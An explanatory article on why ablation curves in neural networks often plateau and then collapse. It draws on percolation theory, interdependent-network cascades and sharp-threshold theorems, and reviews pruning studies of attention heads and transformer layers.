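# What sudden performance drops under ablation reveal about redundancy in neural networks

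## Ablation curves and three explanations of a sudden drop

Ablation is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network does by removing it. A researcher cancels the part's contribution to the computation, tests the damaged network, and measures how much worse it performs. The term comes from surgery, and the reasoning comes from brain research, where scientists have long inferred what a region does from the abilities that disappear with it. Engineers use the same operation to prune networks, leaving out parts they can remove without hurting performance so that they can run a smaller network.

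When researchers remove parts of a neural network one after another, performance often barely changes for a long stretch and then collapses within a few further removals. The network may have had many spare parts and run out of them. It may instead have depended on a few parts all along, and the researchers finally removed one. Or the shape of the curve may come from how the researchers chose and removed the parts.

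### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training on data. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its result to that list. At any depth, the list equals the token's original numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

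A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") contains the neurons and works on each token separately. Apart from a rescaling step, the equation that Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives for one layer comes to this:

h = x + Attention(x)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

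Here x is the stream entering the layer, h is the stream after the attention block, and x′ is the stream passed to the next layer. Many ablation experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve such layers. Each layer has twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

Each block adds its output to a running sum, so removing a head drops one term from that sum. The calculation still runs to the end, but every later block receives a slightly different input, so the ablation affects much more than the removed head.

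Researchers also have to choose which units to ablate, and "ten percent removed" means little unless the reader knows which units were counted. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of roughly two to four billion weights. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components when counted as heads and whole MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted as single neurons.

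### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A component has no off position. The sum needs some number where the component's output used to go, and the experimenter has to supply it. Write A(x) for the component's output on an input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common replacement values as follows:

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of A(x).
- Mean ablation puts in the average of A over many inputs.
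- Resample ablation puts in A(x′), the component's output on another input x′ drawn at random.

In its GPT-2 small experiments, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) computed a head's mean activation by running 96 prompts through the model, recording the head's activations at every token position and averaging them dimension by dimension. For resampling, it drew one activation per head from the same recordings and used that value throughout, so that random variation in the draw could not be mistaken for a difference between the conditions being compared.

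These methods remove different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt is an English sentence in which one person hands something to another, a head's average output still carries whatever the head contributes to sentences of this kind. That may suit a researcher who cares only about which person receives the object, but not one who wants to know whether the network can do without the head altogether.

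Zero ablation removes all of the head's output, but the head may never output anything close to zero in normal use, in which case later components receive an unusual input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that zeroing a head irrelevant to a task can push later components that do matter outside their usual range. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of the information a component carried about the input, from spoofing, which is the insertion of misleading information by the replacement value. To limit spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation.

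Some experimenters damage weights instead of outputs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) sets weights inside chosen layers to zero at graded severities, such as 75 or 100 percent. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) surveyed older models of brain damage and found that modellers had removed connections or units, scaled weights, and added several kinds of noise, often assuming that these methods were equivalent.

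### The ablation curve

A single ablation measures the difference in performance between the whole network and the network without a given component. An ablation curve extends this to a growing set of components, plotting performance against the number or fraction removed in a stated order. Suppose a model with 144 heads answers 90 percent of questions correctly, 88 percent after 60 heads are removed, and 10 percent after 70. The flat part of the curve is the plateau, and the steep drop between 60 and 70 is the cliff. To produce such a curve, researchers must choose the order of removal, the replacement value, the performance measure, and whether to retrain the network before measuring it.

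There are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads out of 144, and an ablation curve tests only one of them. Researchers either remove components at random or rank them by estimated importance and remove them in order from one end of the ranking, which is called targeted removal. The rankings often come from ablating one component at a time. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model, and found that most contributed very little. Such a score measures a head's importance while all the other heads are still in place. Li and Subramani also ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, to separate the effect of losing particular components from the effect of losing any at all.

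The effect of the replacement value can depend on how much has been pruned. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), the curves for the language model RoBERTa under zero and mean ablation were very close for the first 75 percent of the pruning and noisier after that.

The usual measure for general text prediction is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would score 20. Oskin trained eight copies of one GPT-2-sized design, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Five ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and the three failures ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These scores give some idea of how much perplexity has to rise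 before the change counts as damage.

Narrower tasks call for a narrower measure, such as the logit difference. In one task that Li and Janson use, GPT-2 small is given a sentence in which Mary and John went to the store and Mary gave the apple to somebody, and it should fill in "John". The model assigns each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the score for John minus the score for Mary. This difference can shrink from 4 to 1 while accuracy stays perfect, because the model still scores John above Mary as long as the difference is positive.

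If researchers train the damaged network further, which some papers call healing or fine-tuning, the ablation curve shows what the surviving components can learn to do rather than what they can already do. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, rule out further training from the start. They argue that a network in flight control cannot stop to learn.

### Spare parts, idle parts and vital sets

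Redundancy and unused capacity can both produce a plateau, so a plateau alone doesn't prove redundancy. Components are redundant if each can do a job when the others are removed, and unused if they do nothing for that job even in the intact network. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the name John, and two other heads, C and D, play no part in the task. Removing any one of the four doesn't affect performance, and neither does removing C and D together. Removing both A and B makes the model fail at the task.

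Researchers disagreed about this distinction long before transformers. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviews work that attributes a network's tolerance of damage to spare capacity. It also covers an argument by von Seelen and Mallot that networks use all their resources, so redundancy cannot be the same as a reserve.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove a result that needs neither backups nor idle neurons. Their simplest case is a network with one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, which approximates some target to within an error ε′ when the job allows a larger error ε. If w is the largest weight from any neuron to the output, losing one neuron shifts the output by at most w. The network can therefore lose any N neurons, whichever they are, as long as

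N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w.

With an actual error of 0.02, an allowed error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.01, the network can lose any eight neurons. The slack is precision beyond what the task requires, and it is not located in any particular neuron. A network with the minimum number of neurons for the task has no slack and cannot lose any.

Heads A and B also show that a set of components can be vital even when none of its members is. They form a cut set, a set of components whose joint removal stops a function. It is a minimal cut set because removing either head alone does not stop the function. A single vital component is also a cut set, and ablating components one at a time will reveal it but will miss A and B. A bottleneck is a component, or a small set of them, through which a function must pass, so the term covers both cases.

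Brain damage can produce the same pattern. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) reported that patients with damage to the front of one temporal lobe understood words and pictures about as accurately as healthy people, while most patients with damage on both sides did not. A network model with two halves also performed worse when both halves were damaged than when only one was, even when the total damage was equal, so the amount of tissue lost cannot fully explain the difference. Damage on one side still had an effect that accuracy scores did not capture. Patients who had undergone surgery on one side took two to three times as long as healthy older people on simple tests of meaning.

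### The expectation of graceful degradation

For decades, researchers expected neural networks to have no sudden drops in performance when damaged. In the 1980s, psychologists who modelled the mind with networks of simple units pointed to brain damage, where performance seemed to worsen gradually as cells in a region died, with no critical point at which it broke down. They expected the same of their models and called it graceful degradation. By contrast, one faulty instruction can halt an ordinary computer program.

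Biswas and Venkatesh (1990), in *The Devil and the Network*, called the idea a "folk theorem" and noted that it fails for networks with "grandmother cells", single units that each represent one thing on their own. Experiments on small networks still mostly supported it. Kulakov and colleagues taught 20 pairs of patterns to a network of 2,000 neurons and then disabled neurons at random. The probability of a correct output was 90 percent with 2 percent of the neurons faulty, 60 percent with 5 percent faulty, and 50 percent with 10 percent faulty. However, each figure comes from 1,000 simulations, and an average can decline gradually even if every network fails suddenly, as long as the networks fail at different points. Kulakov and colleagues also warn that a network may hold up until the faults reach some threshold and then fail abruptly.

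Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, also found gradual decline in small networks with feedback loops. The expectation of gradual decline still appears in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025), which states as a theorem that networks degrade gracefully if they learn with dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. Its test network had two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

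This made a sudden drop surprising. If every neuron contributes a little, removing the hundredth should reduce performance about as much as removing the first. A long plateau followed by a collapse looks more like the behavior of the conventional machines to which neural networks were supposed to be an alternative.

### Three explanations of a cliff

One explanation is exhausted redundancy. Several components could do the same job, so performance held up when the first few were removed and dropped once too few remained. Percolation theory, the study of how networks break into disconnected pieces as they lose nodes or links, offers a mathematical model of such a collapse.

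Another explanation is that the removals reached a bottleneck. The function depended on one component or a small set from the beginning, and the components removed earlier contributed little to it. The length of the plateau then depends on when the bottleneck was removed, so it provides no evidence about whether the network had backup components.

The remaining explanation is that the measurement method produced the curve's shape. The network's internal processing may have degraded steadily while accuracy stayed flat, or the effects of the replacement values may have accumulated until they disrupted the later layers. If so, changing the ablation order, replacement value or performance measure would shift the sudden drop or make it gradual.

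All three explanations can apply to the same curve. Suppose eight heads can each find the name John, but all of them need a single MLP block to get the name into the answer. If an experimenter zeroes the least important components first and measures only accuracy, accuracy may stay flat through the first seven heads and drop sharply when the eighth is removed. The heads were redundant, the MLP block was a bottleneck that this removal order never reached, and the logit difference may have been shrinking since the third or fourth head.

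## How networks fall apart when nodes are removed

Percolation theory treats a system as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. In a map of the Internet, the nodes are routers and the links are the connections between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Regardless of what it does, a node counts as working if it can still reach a large part of the network through links, and as lost if it can reach only a few neighbors.

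A graph's redundancy lies in its alternative routes. Removing a node does little harm while other routes lead around it, but does more as those routes run out.

### The giant component and the percolation threshold

Removing nodes from a graph splits it into clusters, groups of nodes that can still reach one another. A giant component is a cluster whose share of all the nodes stays the same as the graph grows, for example 40 percent of a thousand nodes and 40 percent of a million. This share is the order parameter of percolation, and the percolation threshold is the fraction of nodes removed when it reaches zero.

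Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the threshold for any large graph with random wiring. The reasoning starts at a node in the giant component and follows one of its links. The node at the other end is not a typical one, because a node with ten links is ten times as likely to turn up this way as a node with one link. Its average degree is

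κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree in the graph and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. One of these κ links is the link just followed, so κ − 1 links lead onward. If each node leads to more than one further node on average, the cluster keeps growing. If it leads to fewer than one, the cluster dies out.

After the random removal of a fraction f of the nodes, an onward link still ends at a surviving node with probability 1 − f. The average number of onward steps falls to (κ − 1)(1 − f), and the giant component disappears when this number reaches one:

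(κ − 1)(1 − f) = 1, which gives f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

The derivation assumes that the branches rarely meet again to form loops. That holds near the threshold in a large random graph, but not in a regular grid.

In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. The degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ = 20/4 = 5 and f = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The graph keeps a giant component until it has lost three quarters of its nodes, at which point each remaining node has an average of one remaining neighbor.

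Randomly removing links gives the same threshold as randomly removing nodes, according to the review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025).

### Networks with hubs

The Internet, the web and many other networks have far more unequal degrees than a random graph. The fraction of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k^−α, so most nodes have a few links, while a small number of hubs have very many. Network scientists call such a graph scale-free.

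Hubs raise the threshold because they increase the mean squared degree, which is a sum of terms proportional to k² × k^−α. When α is 3 or less, that sum grows without limit as the largest degree grows. The mean degree stays finite as long as α is above 2. As the network grows, κ therefore goes to infinity, 1/(κ − 1) goes to zero, and the threshold approaches 1. Random removal mostly hits nodes with few links, which are the most numerous, so enough hubs survive to keep the rest connected.

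For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took α to be about 2.5, which makes κ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100 and the threshold is about 99 percent. The result depends on how large the hubs can get. *Network robustness and fragility* used the same exponent but capped the degree at 100, and found that the network could lose a little more than 80 percent of its nodes before falling apart. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* puts the measured κ of a map of 192,244 routers into the formula and gets 97 percent, though its table of estimated thresholds lists 92 percent for the Internet. The formula uses only the degrees and assumes that nodes are otherwise connected at random, but real routers are not.

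Even when the threshold is high, much of the network can stop working before it is reached. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* studied finite networks in which many nodes have only one link. In a network resembling the Internet, the giant component lasted until 90 percent of the nodes had failed, but when half had failed, it contained only about 25 percent of the surviving nodes.

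### Random failure and targeted attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each, so both had a mean degree of 4. One was a random graph. They built the other by adding nodes one at a time and linking each preferentially to nodes that already had many links, which produces hubs. They then removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or in order from most to least connected, to imitate an attack. They measured the average length of the shortest path between nodes and the size of the largest cluster.

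In the scale-free network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, but removing the most connected 5 percent doubled it. After 18 percent of the nodes were removed, the targeted attack had broken the network into small fragments, while random failure had left a cluster of about 8,000 nodes and some fragments of at most five. A large cluster remained even after 45 percent of the nodes were removed at random. Real networks were even more fragile under attack. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing its most connected 3 percent, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing its most connected 6.7 percent.

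Albert and colleagues report that the random graph breaks up when 28 percent of its nodes are removed, and they describe its responses to failure and attack as similar. But the formula gives a threshold of 75 percent for random removal at this mean degree, so the 28 percent figure can only fit the attack. The order of removal matters in a random graph too, because some nodes have eight links and others have one.

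*Network Science* lists estimated thresholds for ten real networks. Six of them show how widely the gap between random and targeted removal can vary:

| Network | Fraction removed at breakup, random order | Fraction removed at breakup, most connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Protein interactions | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Internet | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| *E. coli* metabolism | 0.96 | 0.49 |
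| Citations | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Random removal shows that most of the email network's nodes are dispensable, while the attack shows that the network depends on a few vital ones. Either result alone would give an incomplete picture. The citation network has so many links per node that it holds together without its hubs.

The extreme case is a star, in which every other node links only to the center. The center is the bottleneck because removing it disconnects all the remaining nodes. In a star of 1,000 nodes, a targeted attack can do this with one removal, while random removal has a 50% chance of removing at least 500 other nodes before the center.

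The performance measure also affects how early the damage shows. In the scale-free network under attack, the average path length had doubled when 5 percent of the nodes were removed, long before the network broke up at 18 percent. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* also found that an attack becomes disruptive before the network reaches its breakup threshold.

### Rankings that go out of date

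An attacker who ranks the nodes only once, at the start, works from a list that becomes less accurate with every removal. For example, two dense groups of nodes might be connected only through two bridge nodes, each carrying half of the shortest paths between the groups. Once the attacker removes one bridge, the other carries all of these paths and its importance doubles, but the original list may still rank it below several busy nodes inside the groups. An attacker who recomputes the ranking removes the second bridge next and cuts the network in two, while one using the old list may take much longer to reach it.

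In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002) measured how two real networks and four model networks fall apart as nodes are removed. They ranked nodes by degree or by betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a node. They computed each ranking either once at the start or again after every removal, which gave four removal orders.

In the scale-free model, the four removal orders did similar damage at first and then diverged. Removing nodes by recomputed betweenness did the most damage, followed by recomputed degree, initial degree and initial betweenness. Recomputing moved betweenness from last place to first. A node's betweenness depends on paths across the whole network, so distant removals can change it, whereas its degree changes only when it loses a neighbor.

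An outdated removal list can also flatten the curve. In a network of 2,010 physicists linked by joint papers, later removals from the initial lists did little further harm because the network had changed so much that the listed nodes no longer mattered. Many had already dropped out of the giant component. The flat stretch was therefore not evidence of robustness.

Recomputing does not always do more damage. Holme and colleagues also tested a small-world network, a ring of local links with a few long shortcuts. Once about a quarter of its nodes were gone, recomputed degree had done the least damage of the four orders. *Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* (2013) found that the most damaging strategy in model networks depended on the wiring. In one email network, all the strategies did equal damage until 12 percent of the nodes were gone.

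Holme and colleagues found the clearest effect of order when they removed links from a random graph. They ranked each link by the product of the degrees at its two ends and recomputed the ranking after every removal. The largest cluster stayed almost the same size until about 70 percent of the links were gone, then shrank very rapidly. None of the other three orders produced this pattern in the same graph, so the order of removal alone caused it. The procedure kept cutting links between well-connected nodes and spared the links that served as bridges, which left long chains that stayed connected until there were no other links to cut.

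### Why ordinary percolation is continuous

The percolation threshold is a definite point, but under random removal the giant component does not vanish in one jump. Let m be the share of all the original nodes that are in the giant component, let p = 1 − f be the share that survive removal, and let c be the mean degree of a random graph. A node belongs to the giant component if it has survived and at least one of its links leads there. The probability that none of them does is e^(−cm), so

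m = p(1 − e^(−cm)).

When m is small, the right-hand side is close to pcm, so a small giant component can persist as long as pc is above 1. As removals bring pc down toward 1, the solution for m falls smoothly to zero. Physicists call this a continuous or second-order transition. *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) states that random percolation is always continuous.

A steep curve measured on a finite network is weak evidence of a true discontinuity, because a continuous decline can look like a jump. In 2009 researchers reported a discontinuous transition, called explosive percolation, in graphs whose links compete to be added under a rule that keeps clusters small. The evidence came mainly from simulations. da Costa and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, showed that the largest cluster grows as a power of the distance from the threshold,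 with an exponent of only about 0.0555. For an ordinary random graph the exponent is 1. Leaving out constant factors, at one millionth beyond the threshold, the largest cluster holds a millionth of the nodes in the ordinary graph and about 46 percent in the explosive one. No simulation of practical size could distinguish this growth from a jump. Riordan and Warnke then proved that all processes of this type are continuous, as *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) recounts.

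### A cascade between two interdependent networks

True discontinuities occur when nodes depend on each other to function. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled a situation like the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003. Power stations depended on communication nodes for control, and the communication nodes depended on the power stations for electricity. In the model, each node in network A and its one partner in network B depend on each other. The two networks have different internal wiring.

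Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate the process with a small example in which a single node fails:

1. Network A loses the node, and the node's partner in B stops working. Without the lost node, A falls into three clusters.
2. The partners of those three clusters form three groups in B. Links in B between different groups stop counting, because the nodes they join have partners that can no longer reach each other. One group had been holding together only through the others, so B falls into four clusters.
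3. Links in A between nodes whose partners are now in different B clusters stop counting as well. A falls into four clusters that match those in B, and the cascade ends.

In large networks, only the giant component keeps working at each stage, and nodes outside it fail along with their partners in the other network. Buldyrev and colleagues gave a formula in their 2009 preprint for the share of nodes left after each stage. For two random graphs with a mean degree of 4, after an initial random loss of 40 percent, it gives 53 percent after the first stage, then 43, 39 and 36 percent. The losses shrink for a while, and 25 percent of the nodes are still working after eleven stages. The next three stages leave 22, 18 and 11 percent, and the fifteenth leaves none in either network, even though nothing more was removed from outside after the initial loss.

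The equation for the final state explains the jump. A node now has to connect to the giant component in both networks, so for two random graphs with equal mean degree the factor in brackets appears twice:

m = p(1 − e^(−cm))².

When m is small, the right-hand side is close to pc²m², which is much smaller than m. A small shared component cannot sustain itself, so m cannot slide to zero. It shrinks to a certain positive size and then has no solution except zero. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that this happens when the surviving fraction p falls to 2.4554/c, with a share of 1.2564/c of the nodes still connected. For a mean degree of 4, the networks collapse at 38.6 percent removed, and the share drops from 31 percent to zero. The two equations give these values:

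| Nodes removed at random | Single network: share of all nodes in giant component | Single network: share of surviving nodes in giant component | Two interdependent networks: share of all nodes in shared giant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 25% | 71% | 94% | 64% |
| 38% | 55% | 89% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 88% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 31% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
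| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the single network's apparent cliff comes from measuring its giant component as a share of the surviving nodes. By that measure, the component stays above 80 percent for almost half the removals and then falls steeply. As a share of all the original nodes, it shrinks from the start, because each removal takes away at least the removed node.

Networks collapse discontinuously only when dependence between nodes is strong. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, review simulations in which only some nodes depended on a partner in another network. The collapse was discontinuous when 80 percent of nodes were dependent and continuous when 10 percent were. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (2010) reports that single networks also collapse discontinuously when dependence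 links between nodes are dense and continuously when they are sparse. Dependence is in a sense the opposite of redundancy, because a node is useless if its partner fails. Dependence also removes the protection that hubs provide against random failure. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so interdependent networks with more unequal degrees break down earlier when nodes fail at random.

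### Sharp thresholds in systems with any wiring

Sudden drops can also occur in a system with no links between its units. Suppose a system has n identical units and works only if at least half of them survive, and each unit is removed independently with probability f. The surviving fraction has mean 1 − f and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)/n), which is about 0.5/√n when f is near 0.5.

With 100 units, the spread is 5 percentage points, and the system works about 87 percent of the time when f is 45 percent and about 18 percent of the time when f is 55 percent. With 10,000 units, the spread is 0.5 percentage points, and the system goes from working 84 percent of the time at f = 49.5 percent to 16 percent at f = 50.5 percent. The larger system fails more abruptly, although its design is the same. An experimenter who removes an exact number of units sees no spread, because a system of 100 units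 always works until the 51st is removed. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the range in which some pairs of finite networks collapse and others survive also narrows as 1/√n.

A theorem extends this to a very broad class of systems. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, consider n units that each survive independently with the same probability p. The theorem has two further conditions. The system must be monotone, meaning that an extra surviving unit never stops it from working. It must also be symmetric: for any two units, some relabelling of all the units puts one in the place of the other without changing which sets of survivors work. If such a system works with probability greater than ε at survival probability p, then it works with probability greater than 1 − ε at

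q = p + c₁ log(1/(2ε)) / log n,

where c₁ is a constant that is the same for every system. The range of p over which the system goes from almost always failing to almost always working therefore shrinks toward zero as n grows. Large symmetric systems have cliffs whatever their wiring. The title of the paper refers to graphs because the units there are the possible links, and renaming the nodes can carry any link to any other. *Discrete mathematics*, a survey, notes that the result holds for every symmetry of this kind.

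The theorem guarantees only slow narrowing. Going from 100 units to 10,000 doubles log n and so halves the bound, while the range for the half-of-n system narrows tenfold. The theorem also leaves c₁ unspecified, so it gives no numerical bound for a system of any particular size. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) sets out a stricter definition of a sharp threshold, which requires the range to be narrow compared with the critical probability itself. A symmetric system can fail to meet this definition when the critical probability is close to zero. *Discrete mathematics* gives the example of a random graph that must contain five separate triangles.

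The theorem concerns the probability of passing a yes-or-no test, so it does not conflict with the continuity of percolation. In a large random graph with a mean degree of 4, the giant component shrinks smoothly as nodes are removed, reaching 10 percent of the original nodes when around 70 percent have been removed. The probability that it still contains at least 10 percent falls from almost 1 to almost 0 within a narrow range around that point.

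In a symmetric system, the position of the cliff is a much better guide to the number of spares than its steepness. Suppose one system of 100 units needs all of them, a second needs half, and a third needs only one, no matter which. All three have steep cliffs, but their chance of working falls to one half when f is about 0.7 percent, about 50 percent and 99.3 percent respectively.

Without symmetry, the average curve can be gradual. A system that depends on one vital unit works with probability 1 − f, which is a straight line. If two units can substitute for each other, the probability is 1 − f², which also has no sharp drop. The system still fails abruptly in each run, but averaging hides the drops, as it may have done in the simulations of Kulakov and colleagues. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (2018) describes a related theorem of Friedgut's, which implies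 that a monotone system has a sharp threshold unless its behavior comes close to depending on only a few units. A steep drop at one point is therefore evidence against a small bottleneck only if it appears in the average over many random orders.

The theorem does not cover ranked removal, because the units no longer have equal and independent chances of survival. A ranked curve with a yes-or-no measure has a cliff for a simpler reason. If removals can only do harm, then in any fixed order a working system stops working at exactly one removal. The cliff is one unit wide however many spares the system had, and its position depends on both the order and the system. Every order reaches the cliff at the same removal only when all sets of survivors of the same size are equally good, as in the half-of-n system.

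## The case for redundancy

If redundancy explains the cliff, the length of the plateau measures a network's spare capacity. Such capacity is plausible because engineers fix the number of layers and heads before training, and nothing in training forces the model to need all of them. The main evidence comes from pruning, where researchers have often removed a large share of a working model before its test scores dropped.

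### Attention heads

Early support came from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which zeroed attention heads in BERT and in an English-to-French translation model. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

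"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) reports removing attention heads across all layers of a translation model and of BERT, in steps of 10 percent, starting with the heads to which each model's error was least sensitive. Without retraining, the translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads and BERT about 40 percent with no noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

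These percentages are averages over very different parts of the model. In most layers, a single head was enough. One exception was the last layer that carries information from the English sentence to the French one. Keeping only its best head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 13.6 points from 36.

Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German-to-English model at successive stages of its training. After one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40 percent of its heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of its score. So the plateau developed during training, as some heads came to matter much less than others. This could happen if those heads had become backups or if they had stopped doing much.

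### Removing whole layers

The best-known result on layers comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Their reasoning starts from the residual stream. If x₀ is the stream entering the first layer and fₗ is what layer l adds to it, the output of a model with L layers is

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum, which is the same as zero-ablating everything the layer adds. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and so 80 such terms. If each term depended only on x₀, losing one would probably matter little.

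The terms are not independent, however, because deleting a layer changes the input to every later layer. This change is small if the deleted layer barely altered the stream, and it affects fewer layers if the deleted layer is near the end of the network. Researchers should therefore be able to remove blocks of layers whose output closely resembles their input, and most of these blocks should be deep in the network.

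To find such blocks, Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the stream entering layer l and the stream entering layer l + n, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (|xₗ| |xₗ₊ₙ|) ).

The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For each n, the researchers averaged d over many texts, found the starting layer with the smallest average, and deleted n layers beginning with that one. The best block of ten layers may not contain the best block of nine, so the curve does not show the effect of removing layers one by one in a fixed order.

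They then retrained each damaged model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. With four options per question, guessing scores 25 percent. Across seven models, accuracy stayed fairly flat and then fell to chance at these points:

| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy reached chance |
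|---|---|
| Llama-2 (three sizes) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (two sizes) | 20% |

Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, followed the same pattern. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning, as expected if the plateau measures spare capacity. Retraining extended the plateau on MMLU only slightly.

Llama-2 can lose about half its layers, but only if they are chosen carefully. In the 7B model, removing random or shallow layers did more damage than removing the block with the smallest angular distance. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on position when they deleted five neighboring layers at a time from four models. Deleting early layers brought accuracy on a common-sense test close to chance, deleting layers after the middle did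 little harm, and deleting the last few was harmful again.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule on Llama-2-70B, removing the deepest layers first but keeping the last one. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly toward chance. With retraining, it was close to the accuracy they got by removing carefully chosen blocks. They concluded that retraining repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge, which is plausible given how little retraining they did. But when layers are removed in this order, accuracy plateaus only after retraining, so the plateau is not evidence that the original model had spare capacity.

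### Loss and accuracy at the cliff

The same experiments give a reason to doubt that the cliff marks the point where capacity runs out. Gromov and colleagues also measured the loss on next-token prediction, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In the retrained models, loss rose slowly and roughly linearly as they removed more layers, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. For Llama-2-70B, accuracy collapsed between 40 and 50 percent of layers removed, but loss continued to rise slowly until at least 80 percent.

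Each layer removed made the model's predictions slightly worse, but scores on the question test did not reflect the damage until late. The loss rose before the cliff, which suggests that the removed layers were not entirely spare, and it did not jump at the cliff, which suggests that the model had not run out of something essential there.

Without retraining, however, the loss rose fairly sharply to the level of random guessing, at about the same fraction of layers removed as the accuracy cliff. This jump appears even though loss is a smoother measure than accuracy, so the cliffs in the study cannot all be explained by accuracy turning a continuous decline into a sudden one. Gromov and colleagues left open why retraining removes the jump in loss but not the drop in accuracy.

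*Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) reports a similar split in language models compressed by removing both weights and tokens. Scores on language-understanding tasks fell by 10 percent over the first 30 percent of compression, then by a further 25 percent between 30 and 60 percent. Text prediction stayed stable only over the first 10 percent of compression, then declined roughly linearly.

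### Layers that are spare for one task

Since the loss rose from the start, the removed layers must have been doing something. Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers might matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, or that they might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. They compared these explanations by giving the pruned Llama-2-70B three more tests. Its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell with any amount of pruning. But the plateau remained when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, which counts against the second explanation.

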